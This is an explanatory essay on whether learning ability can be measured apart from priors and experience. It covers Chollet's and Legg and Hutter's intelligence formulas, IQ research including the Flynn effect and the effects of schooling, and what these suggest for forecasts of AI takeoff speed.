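# Can intelligence be measured apart from priors and training data, and what does the answer imply for takeoff speed?

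## The question and why forecasters care about it

Psychologists have given people intelligence tests since the early twentieth century, and AI researchers now give comparable tests to machines. A score on any of these tests depends on how well the test-taker learns, what they started with, and how much they practiced beforehand. Suppose two programs each solve 80 out of 100 puzzles. One trained on puzzles of that kind for the equivalent of a human lifetime, and the other trained for an hour. Most people would guess that the second program is the better learner and would do better on some kind of puzzle new to both. That guess could be wrong, because the programmers may have written most of the solution into the second program before its training began.

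Researchers disagree about whether anyone can separate these influences, and about whether learning ability is even a single thing that could be separated from the rest. People who forecast AI progress care because the source of a machine's abilities may affect how fast it can improve. If those abilities come from better learning, the machine might improve as fast as someone can rewrite its software, but one that relies on a huge stock of examples may have to wait for more.

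### Skill and learning ability

Skill is performance on a given task at a given time, whatever its source. Learning ability is how well a system turns what it starts with and what it experiences into new skills. In people, skill is fairly good evidence of learning ability. As François Chollet (2019) explains in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used some general ability to learn it, and that ability would have helped them learn other things too. The inference fails for machines, because a chess program can reach the same strength by a method that is useless for anything except chess and similar board games.

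Chollet, who was an AI researcher at Google when he wrote the paper, describes two ways developers can increase a system's skill without improving its ability to learn. One is to add priors, meaning whatever a system has before it starts learning a task, such as innate knowledge, architecture or hand-written rules. In the 1960s the computer scientist Thomas Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric analogy problems like those in IQ tests. Evans had worked out the abstract form of the problems himself and coded the solution, so Chollet attributes the intelligence to Evans rather than to the program.

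The other way is to add experience, the information a system receives while learning, which includes training data, practice and feedback. Chollet's example is a lookup table that stores each situation from training with the right action and, for a new situation, returns the action stored with the nearest match. Given unlimited training data, such a table could play any video game well. The added data would not improve its ability to handle situations unlike the stored ones, because that ability depends only on the rule for deciding which situations count as near.

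Chollet wrote in 2019 that the deep learning systems of the day worked much like this table, though he allowed that later ones might do better. His example was OpenAI Five, a program that trained on 45,000 years of play of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found strategies that beat it reliably. This may be partly because the release let many people search for a weakness at once. But the program also handled only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, so its training had not covered the full game.

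The table lacks generalization, which is success in situations that differ from those in training. Chollet adds that a situation can be new to a system without being new to its developer. If the developer foresaw the case and wrote a rule for it, the system's success is evidence about the developer.

Sample efficiency is how little experience a system needs to reach a fixed level of skill. It is often the best available measure of learning ability, but it also depends on what the system knew at the start. A program with all the right rules written in needs no experience, so its sample efficiency is perfect even though it has learned nothing. Comparing two systems' sample efficiency is therefore informative about their learning ability only if they started with roughly the same knowledge.

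With language models, it is hard to decide where to start counting experience. Developers first pretrain a model on a broad body of text and other data, which is the largest stage of its training. Suppose a user then gives the model an unfamiliar task with three worked examples, and the model does it correctly. This is remarkable sample efficiency if we count only from the new task and treat everything the model got from pretraining as a prior. But if we count from the start of pretraining, the model has had more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and the figure of three examples is misleading. A similar question arises for people, since evolution partly shaped their abilities before birth.

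Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now has his own AI company, explained his doubts about current systems on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 by comparing two students. One wants to be the best competitive programmer and practises for 10,000 hours. The other, in Wegner's summary of the interview, practises for 100 hours and has a deep and flexible understanding. Sutskever thought the models of the time resembled the first student, very quick on problems like those in training and brittle elsewhere. This is only an analogy, but it applies the contrast between skill and learning ability to systems people actually use.

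Psychologists have an older version of the distinction. In 1943 Raymond Cattell divided general intelligence into fluid intelligence, the ability to solve novel reasoning problems with little help from earlier learning, and crystallized intelligence, the use of learned knowledge and procedures. Chollet maps crystallized intelligence onto skill and fluid intelligence onto the ability to acquire skill, although his notion of intelligence also includes memory.

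Cattell's former student John Horn used a puzzle to illustrate the difference. A hospital has 100 patients. Some of them, an even number, have one leg and wear a shoe, and half of the rest are barefoot. How many shoes are the patients wearing? A pupil who has done algebra can call the number of one-legged patients x, write x + ½(100 − x) × 2, and get 100. A younger child might reason that the two-legged patients average one shoe each, because half wear two and half wear none. The one-legged patients also wear one each, so the total is again 100. A marker who sees only the answer cannot tell which method a child used.

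### Definition, measurement and improvement

Arguments on this subject tend to run three questions together:

- Can anyone define learning ability apart from priors and data?
- Can anyone measure it apart from them?
- Can anyone improve it apart from them?

Intelligence is hard to define apart from priors because no learner can succeed without them. By the No Free Lunch theorem, any two optimization algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible problems, so an algorithm can beat chance only by assuming something about the problems it will meet. A definition of intelligence therefore has to account for priors. Chollet's formula does this by measuring the skill a system gains relative to its priors and experience.

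He also has to decide which priors to correct for. He corrects for innate knowledge about objects or numbers but not for built-in learning strategies, because he regards those strategies as part of intelligence itself. In a footnote he grants that the line is subjective, since knowledge also helps people acquire skills. The brain's machinery for navigating in two dimensions, for example, could fall on either side. The definition is workable if only a few cases are borderline, but if most of what makes a good learner good is knowledge of this sort, there may not be much left to define.

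Measurement can fail even when the definition of intelligence is sound. A tester has to know what a system started with and what experience it has had since, and nobody has a complete record of that for a child. The usual remedy is to set tasks that should be new to every test-taker. Designers of human tests mostly assume that test-takers have not rehearsed, but Chollet points out that this assumption is hard to enforce for machines, because developers can study the tasks and prepare a system for them.

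The question about improvement is whether someone could change a system so that it gets more skill out of the same knowledge and data. The answer doesn't follow from the answers about definition and measurement. Engineers might find a better training method without an agreed measure of learning ability. Or researchers might have a good measure and find that learning ability rarely rises unless someone adds knowledge.

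Forecasts of sudden AI progress depend mainly on improvement, because algorithms can change faster than some data can be gathered. A research team can rewrite a training algorithm in days or weeks, but finding out how a drug affects patients over five years takes five years. Definition and measurement matter less directly. Without them, it is hard to tell whether past progress came from better algorithms or better data, and so hard to predict what would happen if the algorithms improved and the data stayed the same.

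### Takeoff speed

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level, and takeoff speed is how fast that happens. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if months or years, and slow if decades or centuries. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, considers this close to common usage but says the criteria for when a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous.

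Ajeya Cotra makes a similar complaint on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Takeoff is classically defined as the period from artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most intellectual work, to superintelligence, and she finds both terms imprecise. She prefers to look at progress in physical technology. If AI could do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics in 2028, she asks, how many years of progress at the old human pace would those fields then make in each calendar year?

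On the fast view Cotra describes, AI that fully automates AI research sets off a feedback loop in software and becomes vastly superhuman within months. It then needs months at most, and perhaps only days, to create technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, the feedback loop must also include the physical side of building AI, so the transformation takes years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics about AI risk expect no takeoff at all, and think that automating science would speed research up modestly or just keep it from stagnating.

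Much policy depends on which of these is right. If a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons technology, the leading country could probably impose its will on everyone else. The case for slowing down is also affected, because a delay of a year or two is worth a lot if each year would otherwise bring a century's worth of new technology, and much less if AI adds half a percentage point to economic growth.

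Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes the disagreement in economic terms. He thinks most people in the AI safety community expect growth to become explosive eventually but disagree about how large AI's impact will be before then. On the slow view, general AI systems earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth explodes, and full automation of the economy then looks like a natural extension of the trend. On the fast view, they earn less before that point, possibly millions of times less. Christiano has also proposed a test, quoted by AI Impacts, that counts takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

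Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of fast takeoff, objected to this framing. He mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds, with no period of spectacular growth for economists to record. He was willing to argue that no four-year doubling of output would come before a one-year doubling, provided that an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counts as one. So the test separates the two men's predictions, though Yudkowsky thought its wording missed his point.

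Forecasts of takeoff speed disagree partly because forecasters choose different start and end points. Tom Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, usually measures from AI that can do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to AI that can do all of them. When he counted tasks in AI research and development instead, he forecast a slower takeoff, with about a 10% chance that it takes less than a year and a 70% chance that it takes less than ten.

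### From learning ability to takeoff

Someone who thinks that learning ability is separable from content, and that software can raise it, has a simple argument for forecasting sudden growth. A better learner gets more out of existing data, including skill at AI research, which it can use to build a still better learner. This loop does not have to wait for new data from the world. Steven Byrnes defends a view of this kind in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered yet, and he cites the human brain as proof that such a core can exist. He expects a far more powerful and compute-efficient kind of AI to emerge from it suddenly, in one place, with the rest of the world unprepared.

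Someone who thinks that capability is mostly accumulated content will expect its growth to be limited by how fast people and machines produce text, experimental results and worked solutions. On this view, a better learner would only get through the existing stock sooner. A contributor to the online discussion *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds* gave an example that seems to fit. Cavemen and modern humans may be fairly close in initial learning potential, yet modern humans are much better at achieving goals in an environment full of tools. But the contributor was not arguing for gradual takeoff, and suspected that its proponents overlook this same difference when they compare early humans with chimpanzees.

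Neither inference necessarily holds. A simple core of intelligence might still take a long time to find and get working. One reader replied to *Foom & Doom 1* that a 30-page guide could convey the core of modern language models, but that reaching them took many years of research. Content might also accumulate quickly if thousands of copies of an AI system can gather or generate it at the same time.

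## Intelligence tests for people: schooling, practice and rising scores

Psychologists were trying to measure ability apart from learning long before there were machines to test. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon devised the first intelligence test early in the twentieth century to distinguish children with mental disabilities from children with behaviour problems. Intelligence tests often include vocabulary, arithmetic and general knowledge, which favour people who have had more schooling or who grew up with the language of the test. Some later designers tried to remove that advantage by leaving out words and facts.

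The best-known result is Raven's Progressive Matrices, which John C. Raven and Lionel Penrose developed in 1936. Its 60 multiple-choice questions get progressively harder. Each shows a pattern with one piece missing, and the test-taker picks the piece that completes it. For example, the shapes in a three-by-three grid might change from circles to squares to triangles going down, while their number rises from one to three going across. If the bottom right corner is empty, the answer is three triangles. Solving this requires no reading and no knowledge of history or science. Psychologists regard the matrices as a test of fluid intelligence, Cattell's term for reasoning about new problems. Cattell published a "Culture Fair" test with a similar aim in 1949.

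### The general factor

Around the time Binet was working on his test, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed unrelated. He proposed that a single factor of general intelligence, which he called g, contributed to performance on all of them. Psychologists estimate g by factor analysis. In the simplest version, a person's score on test i is λᵢ × g + sᵢ, where g is the person's level of the general factor, λᵢ (the test's loading) is how strongly the test depends on g, and sᵢ is the effect of whatever influences that test alone, including luck.

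We can't observe g directly, but we can calculate the loadings from the correlations between tests. If we put all the scores on a common scale, and assume that the s terms are unrelated to g and to each other, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. Suppose test A correlates 0.56 with B and 0.40 with C, and B correlates 0.35 with C. Then the square of A's loading is 0.56 × 0.40 ÷ 0.35 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8. The same steps give 0.7 for B and 0.5 for C. With more than three tests, usually no set of loadings fits exactly, so the analyst looks for the closest fit. An estimate of someone's g is then a weighted average of their scores, with more weight on tests with higher loadings.

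In *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) analysed scores from ten tests that 1,091 people in Scotland took at about the age of 70. The tests included retelling a story, copying patterns with blocks and repeating digits backwards. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with coefficients from 0.16 to 0.62, and a single factor accounted for about 43% of the total variation. The researchers also tried models with two, three and four factors, but the model that fit best had one general factor and allowed for overlap between some pairs of tests.

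A common factor such as g summarizes correlations without explaining them. Chollet compares g to physical fitness. If we tested people on sprinting, marathons, swimming and sit-ups, the results would all correlate, and factor analysis would produce a general fitness factor. But fitness depends on many separate things, and even a very fit person is helpless in most of the universe, including at the bottom of the ocean. So g could be real and useful without being a single mechanism in the brain, or general in any absolute sense.

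### Rising scores

Average scores have changed a lot from one generation to the next. They should barely have changed if matrices measured something that schooling and culture hardly touch, because a population's genes change slowly. In *Massive IQ Gains in 14 Nations*, Flynn (1987) compared data from 14 countries and found gains of 5 to 25 points in a single generation. IQ scales have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so a gain of 15 points would take an average person to about the 84th percentile of the previous generation. Some of the largest gains were on culture-reduced tests and tests of fluid intelligence. In Norway, scores rose on a culture-reduced test while falling on other tests.

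The pattern also appears outside rich countries. *IQ on the Rise* compares children in Embu, a rural area of Kenya, between 1984 and 1998 and finds the largest gains on Raven's matrices. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* reports that scores worldwide rose by about 30 points between 1909 and 2013, with gains of 35 points on fluid tests and 25 on crystallized ones. The designers of culture-reduced tests would have expected smaller gains on fluid tests than on crystallized ones.

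Flynn wrote in *Solving the IQ Puzzle*, in Scientific American, that either today's children are far brighter than their parents or IQ tests are, at least in some circumstances, poor measures of intelligence. The first option is hard to accept in full, because a rise of 30 points implies that the average person of 1909 would score about 70 by the standards of 2013, around the usual cut-off for intellectual disability.

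One reply is that the gains are real but are not gains in g. If only g had risen, each test should have risen in proportion to its loading on g. Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, checked this with 1,187 twins from Louisville, Kentucky, who took a standard children's test at various ages between 1957 and 1999. The data covered several generations of children and three versions of the test, and some children took more than one version. This was useful because a change in either the generation or the version can look like a change in ability. The general factor rose by about 3 points per decade, but 8 of the 11 subtests departed from the proportional pattern. Picture and block tests tended to rise more than their loadings predicted, and verbal tests less.

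The departures were mostly small to moderate, and the model with a single general factor fitted the data rather poorly, so this is not strong evidence that g did not change. Giangrande and colleagues also reject the label "hollow", which some psychologists apply to gains that don't follow g. They point out that nobody calls the harm from iodine deficiency or a brain injury unimportant, though it doesn't follow g exactly either. They regard g as a statistical summary and argue that people's cognitive abilities can improve without improving in proportion to it.

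The same issue arises in Austria, where scores rose between 2005 and 2018 while correlations among the tests weakened (*Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*). The weaker correlations could mean people are specializing more. They don't directly show that the average level of g fell, because correlations also depend on the tests' loadings on g and on how much scores vary for other reasons.

The rise has also stopped in some places. Fluid scores in representative samples of German students fell between 2012 and 2022, and *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* lists stagnating or declining scores in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands and the United States. One suggestion is that better nutrition and medical care have already produced most of the gains they can, which would explain a plateau better than a fall. If scores stop rising when living conditions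 stop improving, then they depend on living conditions, so these reversals don't support the idea of a test that is independent of background.

The Flynn effect is not clear evidence that capability is mostly accumulated knowledge, so it does not clearly support gradual takeoff. Better schooling may have raised scores by giving children more knowledge, but better nutrition before and after birth may also have raised them by improving children's ability to learn. Psychologists have not been able to determine from a century of test scores how much of the gain came from each.

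### Schooling and practice

Schooling is easier to isolate than the other causes. People with more education score higher, but that could be because high scorers stay in school. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 142 estimates from 42 datasets, covering more than 600,000 people, and used only studies with some way around this problem. Overall, an extra year of education raised scores by roughly 1 to 5 points. The estimates vary with the kind of comparison, as *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* sets out:

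| Who is compared | Average age at the later test | IQ points per extra year |
|---|---|---|
| Children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 10 | 5.23 |
| People who were at school before and after a rise in the leaving age | 48 | 2.06 |
| People with similar earlier scores but different amounts of later education | 63 | 1.20 |

The cut-off comparison works because two children born days apart can differ by a year of school. In an Israeli study of over 12,000 children, a year of school raised scores about twice as much as a year of age did. Norway provided a good natural experiment on the leaving age when it raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, one area at a time. Tests of young men entering military service imply a gain of 3.7 points for each extra year of school.

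The estimate of 1.20 points is the least secure. A single childhood test measures ability with some error, so two people with the same score may differ in ability, and the more able one is more likely to go to university. Some of the apparent benefit of higher education may therefore be a difference in ability that already existed, and *A formal model* argues that correcting for the measurement error shrinks the estimated effect.

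Schooling also raises scores on tests of reasoning. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found benefits in every broad category of ability they examined. In *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022) found that months of schooling raised both fluid and crystallized scores among 6,567 children aged 9 to 11.

It is less clear whether schooling makes people better at learning. The Scottish participants had also taken an intelligence test at 11, so Ritchie, Bates and Deary could estimate what their years of education had added by age 70. They compared models in which education raised the general factor, g, and through it scores on every test, with one in which education raised scores on particular tests directly. The direct model fitted best, with links from education to seven of the ten tests, including a matrix-reasoning test much like Raven's. So schooling may raise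 a person's score on matrices without changing the general factor they are meant to measure. The evidence is observational, since the participants' circumstances and choices decided how long they stayed in school, but it fits the idea that schools teach ways of handling abstract problems.

Practice has a similar effect in much less time. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, a review of test construction, reports average gains of 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations (about 6 IQ points) when people retake an identical test, and 0.22 to 0.23 (a little over 3 points) when they take a different version. If the new version differs only on the surface, say in its shapes but not its rules, the gain is often almost as large as for an identical test. This suggests that people remember methods as well as answers.

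Scores levelled off around the third sitting in a meta-analysis cited by *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects*. Part of a gain may also come from the test becoming fairer, for instance because the test-taker is less nervous or understands the instructions better. *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* distinguishes this from real growth in ability and from tricks that only help on that test, but a higher score alone doesn't show which of these happened.

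### Why the tests still rank people

IQ scores are still useful despite these problems. The Scottish participants' scores at 11 accounted for about half of the variation in g at 70. Scores also predict educational attainment, job performance, health and lifespan. Graham (2001) notes that the Flynn effect shows how hard it is to compare results over time, but gives little evidence about validity within one period. If everyone in a generation gains 10 points, their ranks stay the same.

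Ranking works as well as it does because the people who take a test together have much in common. They belong to one species, so they start with nearly the same priors, including any innate core knowledge of objects and numbers. Most have also grown up with similar schools, language and media. If two people had exactly the same priors and experience, any lasting difference in their skills would have to come from how well they learn. Even a vocabulary test would then measure learning ability, because the person who knew more words would have learned more from the same conversations and books.

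Real people have only roughly similar backgrounds, and the more their backgrounds differ, the less accurately their scores compare their ability to learn. The comparison may be good between classmates. Between a child who left school at 14 and one who stayed until 18, the schooling estimates suggest an error of several points, and across a century the error could be 30 points. The designers of culture-reduced tests hoped that the right questions would remove the need for similar backgrounds. Their tests do require less language, but the scores are still evidence about learning only when the people compared have similar backgrounds.

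An IQ of 115 means a score one standard deviation above the average of a reference group. It is not an amount of intelligence in the way that 70 kilograms is an amount of mass. Test publishers periodically reset the average to 100 using a new sample of people.

### Comparing a person with a machine

A machine doesn't belong to the reference group. Its designers may have given it fewer priors than a baby has, or far more, and its training may include thousands of puzzles like those on the test. Psychologists can estimate how much a second sitting or an extra year of school raises a person's score because they have studied many people who differed by about that much practice or schooling. There are no comparable studies for estimating how many points to subtract from a machine's score for training on much of the internet.

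Chollet also complains that IQ tests depend on a lot of prior knowledge that is never listed. This does little harm when testing people, since nearly everyone can see a triangle as an object separate from its background. But a program might fail a matrix puzzle because it lacks this ability, not because it reasons badly. Differences in prior knowledge can therefore make a machine look less intelligent than it is, as well as more.

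The general factor doesn't transfer to machines either. A test's loading on that factor describes how scores vary together in some population of test-takers. Repeating digits backwards is informative about people because it strains their working memory, and people who do it well tend to do well on other tests. But a program that reverses a million digits may be unable to do anything else. Researchers made a similar mistake about chess. In 1973 the AI pioneer Allen Newell wrote that psychologists already knew that chess involved planning, search and several kinds of learning. He was right about people, but IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, could only play chess.

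Comparing two generations of AI models has the same weakness as comparing two generations of people. If this year's model beats last year's on matrix puzzles, it may learn better, or it may have trained on more puzzles. A forecaster who takes the higher score as proof of better learning will tend to overestimate how much a further change in software could achieve without new data. Unlike Flynn, developers can record what each model trained on, and can train two models on the same data to see which learns more.

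## Two formulas for intelligence: Legg and Hutter, and Chollet

An IQ score ranks a person among other people, so it has no clear meaning for a machine. The AI theorists Legg and Hutter tried to avoid this problem in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) with a formula that applies to any system, and Chollet published a rival formula in 2019. Legg and Hutter's formula measures what an agent achieves, regardless of what it started with. Chollet's corrects for priors and experience, so it is the more direct attempt to measure learning ability. Both use Kolmogorov complexity, a measure of how much information something contains.

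### Complexity and the need for assumptions

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of 0s and 1s is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a trillion 0s has low complexity, because a short program can print 0 in a loop. A record of a trillion coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than strings of that length. Fewer than one in a thousand of those strings has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

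The answer depends on which computer runs the program. Theorists choose a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation, as the reference machine. Putting a translator in front of a program lets it run on a different machine, so switching machines raises a string's complexity by at most the translator's length. If the string is long and the translator is short, the choice of machine hardly matters.

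No program can calculate the complexity of every string. To be sure that a program is the shortest one that produces a string, we would have to run all the shorter ones, but some of them never stop, and there is no general way to tell which. Finding a short program for a string therefore shows that the string's complexity is no higher than that program's length, but not how much lower it might be.

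The No Free Lunch theorem explains why any formula for intelligence has to favour some problems over others. Suppose someone sees three binary digits and has to guess a fourth. There are 16 possible sequences of four digits, and each three-digit beginning is followed by 0 in one sequence and 1 in another. Every rule is therefore right in exactly 8 of the 16 cases, whether it is "repeat the last digit" or "always say 0". A guesser can beat chance only if some sequences are more likely than others and the rule suits the more likely ones.

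The theorem assumes that all problems count equally. Legg and Hutter avoid this assumption by giving more weight to simple environments, and Chollet avoids it by considering only tasks that a tester has chosen as worthwhile.

### Reward in every computable environment

Legg and Hutter began with an informal definition, drawn from many earlier ones, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their set-up, the agent takes actions, and the environment responds with observations and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one, which wins half the time. If they are biased, a player who keeps track of the results and adjusts the guesses may do better.

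They define the universal intelligence of an agent π as:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ whose probabilities a computer could calculate. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which is at most 1, and K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024.

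Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. On an IQ test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those numbers and gives 58 next, but that answer would be marked wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments in the definition but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for weighting them this way.

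The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score. It earns a high reward at chess, but chess is one fairly complex environment with a tiny weight, and Deep Blue fails almost everywhere else. A crude program that tabulates which actions have led to reward would score higher, because it can exploit simple regularities in many environments.

AIXI, an agent Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible score. It uses the formula's weights as its initial beliefs about which environment it is in, updates them as observations arrive, and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still presents the Legg–Hutter score as a formal definition of machine intelligence, while noting that neither AIXI nor the score is computable.

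The measure partly isolates learning ability because it covers infinitely many environments. An agent doesn't know in advance which one it will face, so it usually has to find out by acting. But the formula doesn't take into account how an agent succeeds. The philosopher Ned Block had imagined a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up its answers in a huge table. Legg and Hutter replied that they did not care whether an agent used a clever algorithm or such a table, as long as it worked in a wide range of environments.

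Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, later proved that a lookup table can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. Their version of the measure gives distant rewards less weight than early ones, so a table of what AIXI would do in its first moves is enough if it covers sufficiently many of them. The table would be far too large to build, but the proof shows that priors can produce a high score on this measure, just as they can on the tests of skill that Chollet criticizes.

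### Choosing the reference machine

The score also depends on the reference machine. Suppose that on one machine, environment X takes 1 bit to describe and environment Y takes 10. One agent earns the full reward of 1 in X and nothing in Y, a second agent does the reverse, and they do equally well everywhere else. X adds 2^(−1), or 0.5, to the first agent's score, and Y adds 2^(−10), or about 0.001, to the second's, so the first agent scores about 0.5 higher.

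On a machine that differs only in swapping those two descriptions, X takes 10 bits and Y takes 1. The second agent is now ahead by the same margin, though neither agent has changed. Complexity is an exponent in this formula, so a difference of nine bits, which would be trivial in the complexity of a long string, changes an environment's weight by a factor of 2^9, or 512.

The problem extends beyond a few odd cases. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments of up to 100 bits almost completely determine an agent's score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. A 100-bit translator, which is a very short program, could reorder those simpler environments.

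Leike and Hutter proved that a bad choice of machine can distort the results almost without limit. They described an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a particular policy but permanently stops giving reward once the agent departs from it, and they chose a machine on which this environment is very simple. If AIXI takes its initial beliefs from that machine, it will follow the policy, however pointless, as long as it expects even a little reward from doing so.

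This AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when it is scored on an ordinary machine. Changing only the scoring machine has a similar effect, because for any version of AIXI there is a machine on which it scores almost 0 while other agents score almost 1. Every computable policy, even one that does nothing, also scores close to the maximum on some machine.

More experience would not help the trapped AIXI. While it obeys, the trap looks exactly like a normal environment, so nothing it observes counts against its belief in the trap, and it never takes the risk of finding out. A pure predictor, by contrast, sees what comes next whatever it guessed, so changing the machine adds only a limited number of errors. A learner that chooses its own actions may therefore remain bound by its priors however much experience it gets.

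Leike and Hutter concluded that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". They also called the machines in their proofs unnatural, so a sensible choice of machine might give sensible results, but nobody had found a good criterion for a natural machine. Requiring short translators to and from a standard machine leaves open which machine should be the standard, and might not exclude the traps. A trap machine that makes AIXI follow a given policy whenever it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward needs only about ten extra bits to run ordinary programs. The translator in the other direction can also be short if the policy is simple.

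Alexander and Hutter (2021) offered a partial remedy in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*. They allowed environments to punish agents as well as reward them, and they required a machine on which every environment is as complex as its mirror image, the same environment with rewards and punishments swapped. An agent that ignores rewards scores zero on such a machine, so doing nothing can no longer earn a high score.

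But the condition doesn't settle which of two unrelated environments is simpler, so it leaves the ranking of the X and Y specialists open. Alexander and Hutter suggest that this freedom could be useful. Someone interested in chess could choose a machine on which chess-like environments have short programs, and the formula would then measure chess intelligence. That use is reasonable, but it gives up on a single scale for every possible agent.

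No machine can calculate the score exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that it is computable only in the limit, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test. As of 2007, Legg and Hutter knew of only one formal definition that had produced a usable test, the C-Test, in which people continue sequences such as a, d, g, j. The C-Test grades its questions by a version of complexity that is computable because it also counts a program's running time.

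### Chollet's formula

Chollet rejects a single absolute scale for intelligence because he argues that human intelligence is itself specialized. For example, people are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest unvisited point. He therefore defines intelligence relative to a scope, meaning a chosen set of tasks, and thinks the only scope we can meaningfully assess for now is the tasks that matter to people.

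Chollet also distinguishes an intelligent system from the "skill program" it produces, attributing intelligence to the system and skill to the program. If a training algorithm produces a network that plays chess, the network is the skill program and the algorithm is part of the system.

For each task, the formula calculates:

task weight × Σ [probability of curriculum × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

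The system's intelligence is the average of this quantity over all tasks in the scope. The terms mean the following:

- The scope contains the tasks that the tester values and that the system is able to learn to a sufficient level.
- The task weight is the level of skill that counts as sufficient, multiplied by the value the tester puts on reaching it.
- A curriculum is the series of situations, responses and feedback that the system goes through in training. The sum includes only curricula that lead to sufficient skill, so a system that sometimes fails to learn the task gets a lower score.
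- Priors are the share of the shortest sufficient solution that the initial system already supplies. Irrelevant knowledge costs a system almost nothing.
- Experience is the relevant, new information that training offers at each step, as a share of the same solution. If a fast learner gets all it needs from ten steps and a slow one needs a hundred, the formula ignores the fast learner's remaining ninety steps but counts all hundred for the slow one.

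Generalization difficulty concerns the shortest program that would have got everything right in training. That program may fail afterwards, because it contains nothing that training didn't require. In Chollet's example, points on a line are labelled true or false. In training, the point at −0.75 is false and the point at 0.15 is true, so the short rule "true if above zero" fits both. The test point at −0.1 is true, so the rule gets it wrong. A longer program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right.

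The difficulty is the share of the solution that this shortest training program and the initial system together leave unexplained. Chollet defines it in words as the share they explain, but his formula and discussion imply the opposite. If the shortest training program also works in the test, the difficulty is zero and the system gets no credit for the task.

Suppose the shortest sufficient solution to a task is 1,000 bits long, the task weight is 1, and there is only one possible curriculum. System A starts with 100 relevant bits and receives 300 in training. System B starts with 700 and receives 100. Both reach the required skill, but the difficulty is 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B.

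| | Priors | Experience | Difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 ÷ 0.4 = 1.25 |
| System B | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 ÷ 0.8 = 0.125 |
| System B, with 300 prior bits reclassified | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2 |

A test of skill would give A and B the same score. Chollet's formula gives A ten times B's score, because A went further beyond its training with less information. Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't adjust for either difference.

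The last row gives B's score if someone argues that 300 of its prior bits are part of how it learns and should count as learning ability. The score rises from 0.125 to 0.2, though B hasn't changed. It could rise further because the difficulty also depends on what the initial system contains. If the tester leaves the 300 bits out of that calculation too, the difficulty could rise to as much as 0.4 and the score to 0.8.

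B scores lower than A either way, but reclassification can reverse the ranking of two systems whose scores are closer. A third system with priors of 0.4, experience of 0.1 and a difficulty of 0.55 would score 1.1, slightly below A's score. Reclassifying 100 of its prior bits, with the difficulty held fixed, would raise its score to 1.375, slightly above A's.

### Knowledge or learning strategy?

Chollet's text and his formula are inconsistent on whether such a reclassification is legitimate. In the text, he wants to correct only for innate knowledge, not for learning strategies. But the formula counts as priors everything in the initial system that helps specify the solution, and the initial system includes the learning algorithm. An engineer who builds in a better learning strategy may therefore also raise the system's priors, in which case part of the improvement counts against the system.

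A general rule that takes 50 bits to state can supply at most about 50 bits of any solution, so on a 1,000-bit task it makes little difference whether we count the rule as learning strategy or as knowledge. The choice becomes a problem with large bodies of assumptions that suit our particular world. Chollet lists the assumption of continuity in space and time as a learning strategy, but he counts as knowledge the assumption that objects move continuously and don't suddenly vanish. These are nearly the same assumption, so the borderline cases seem to include some of the most useful priors people have.

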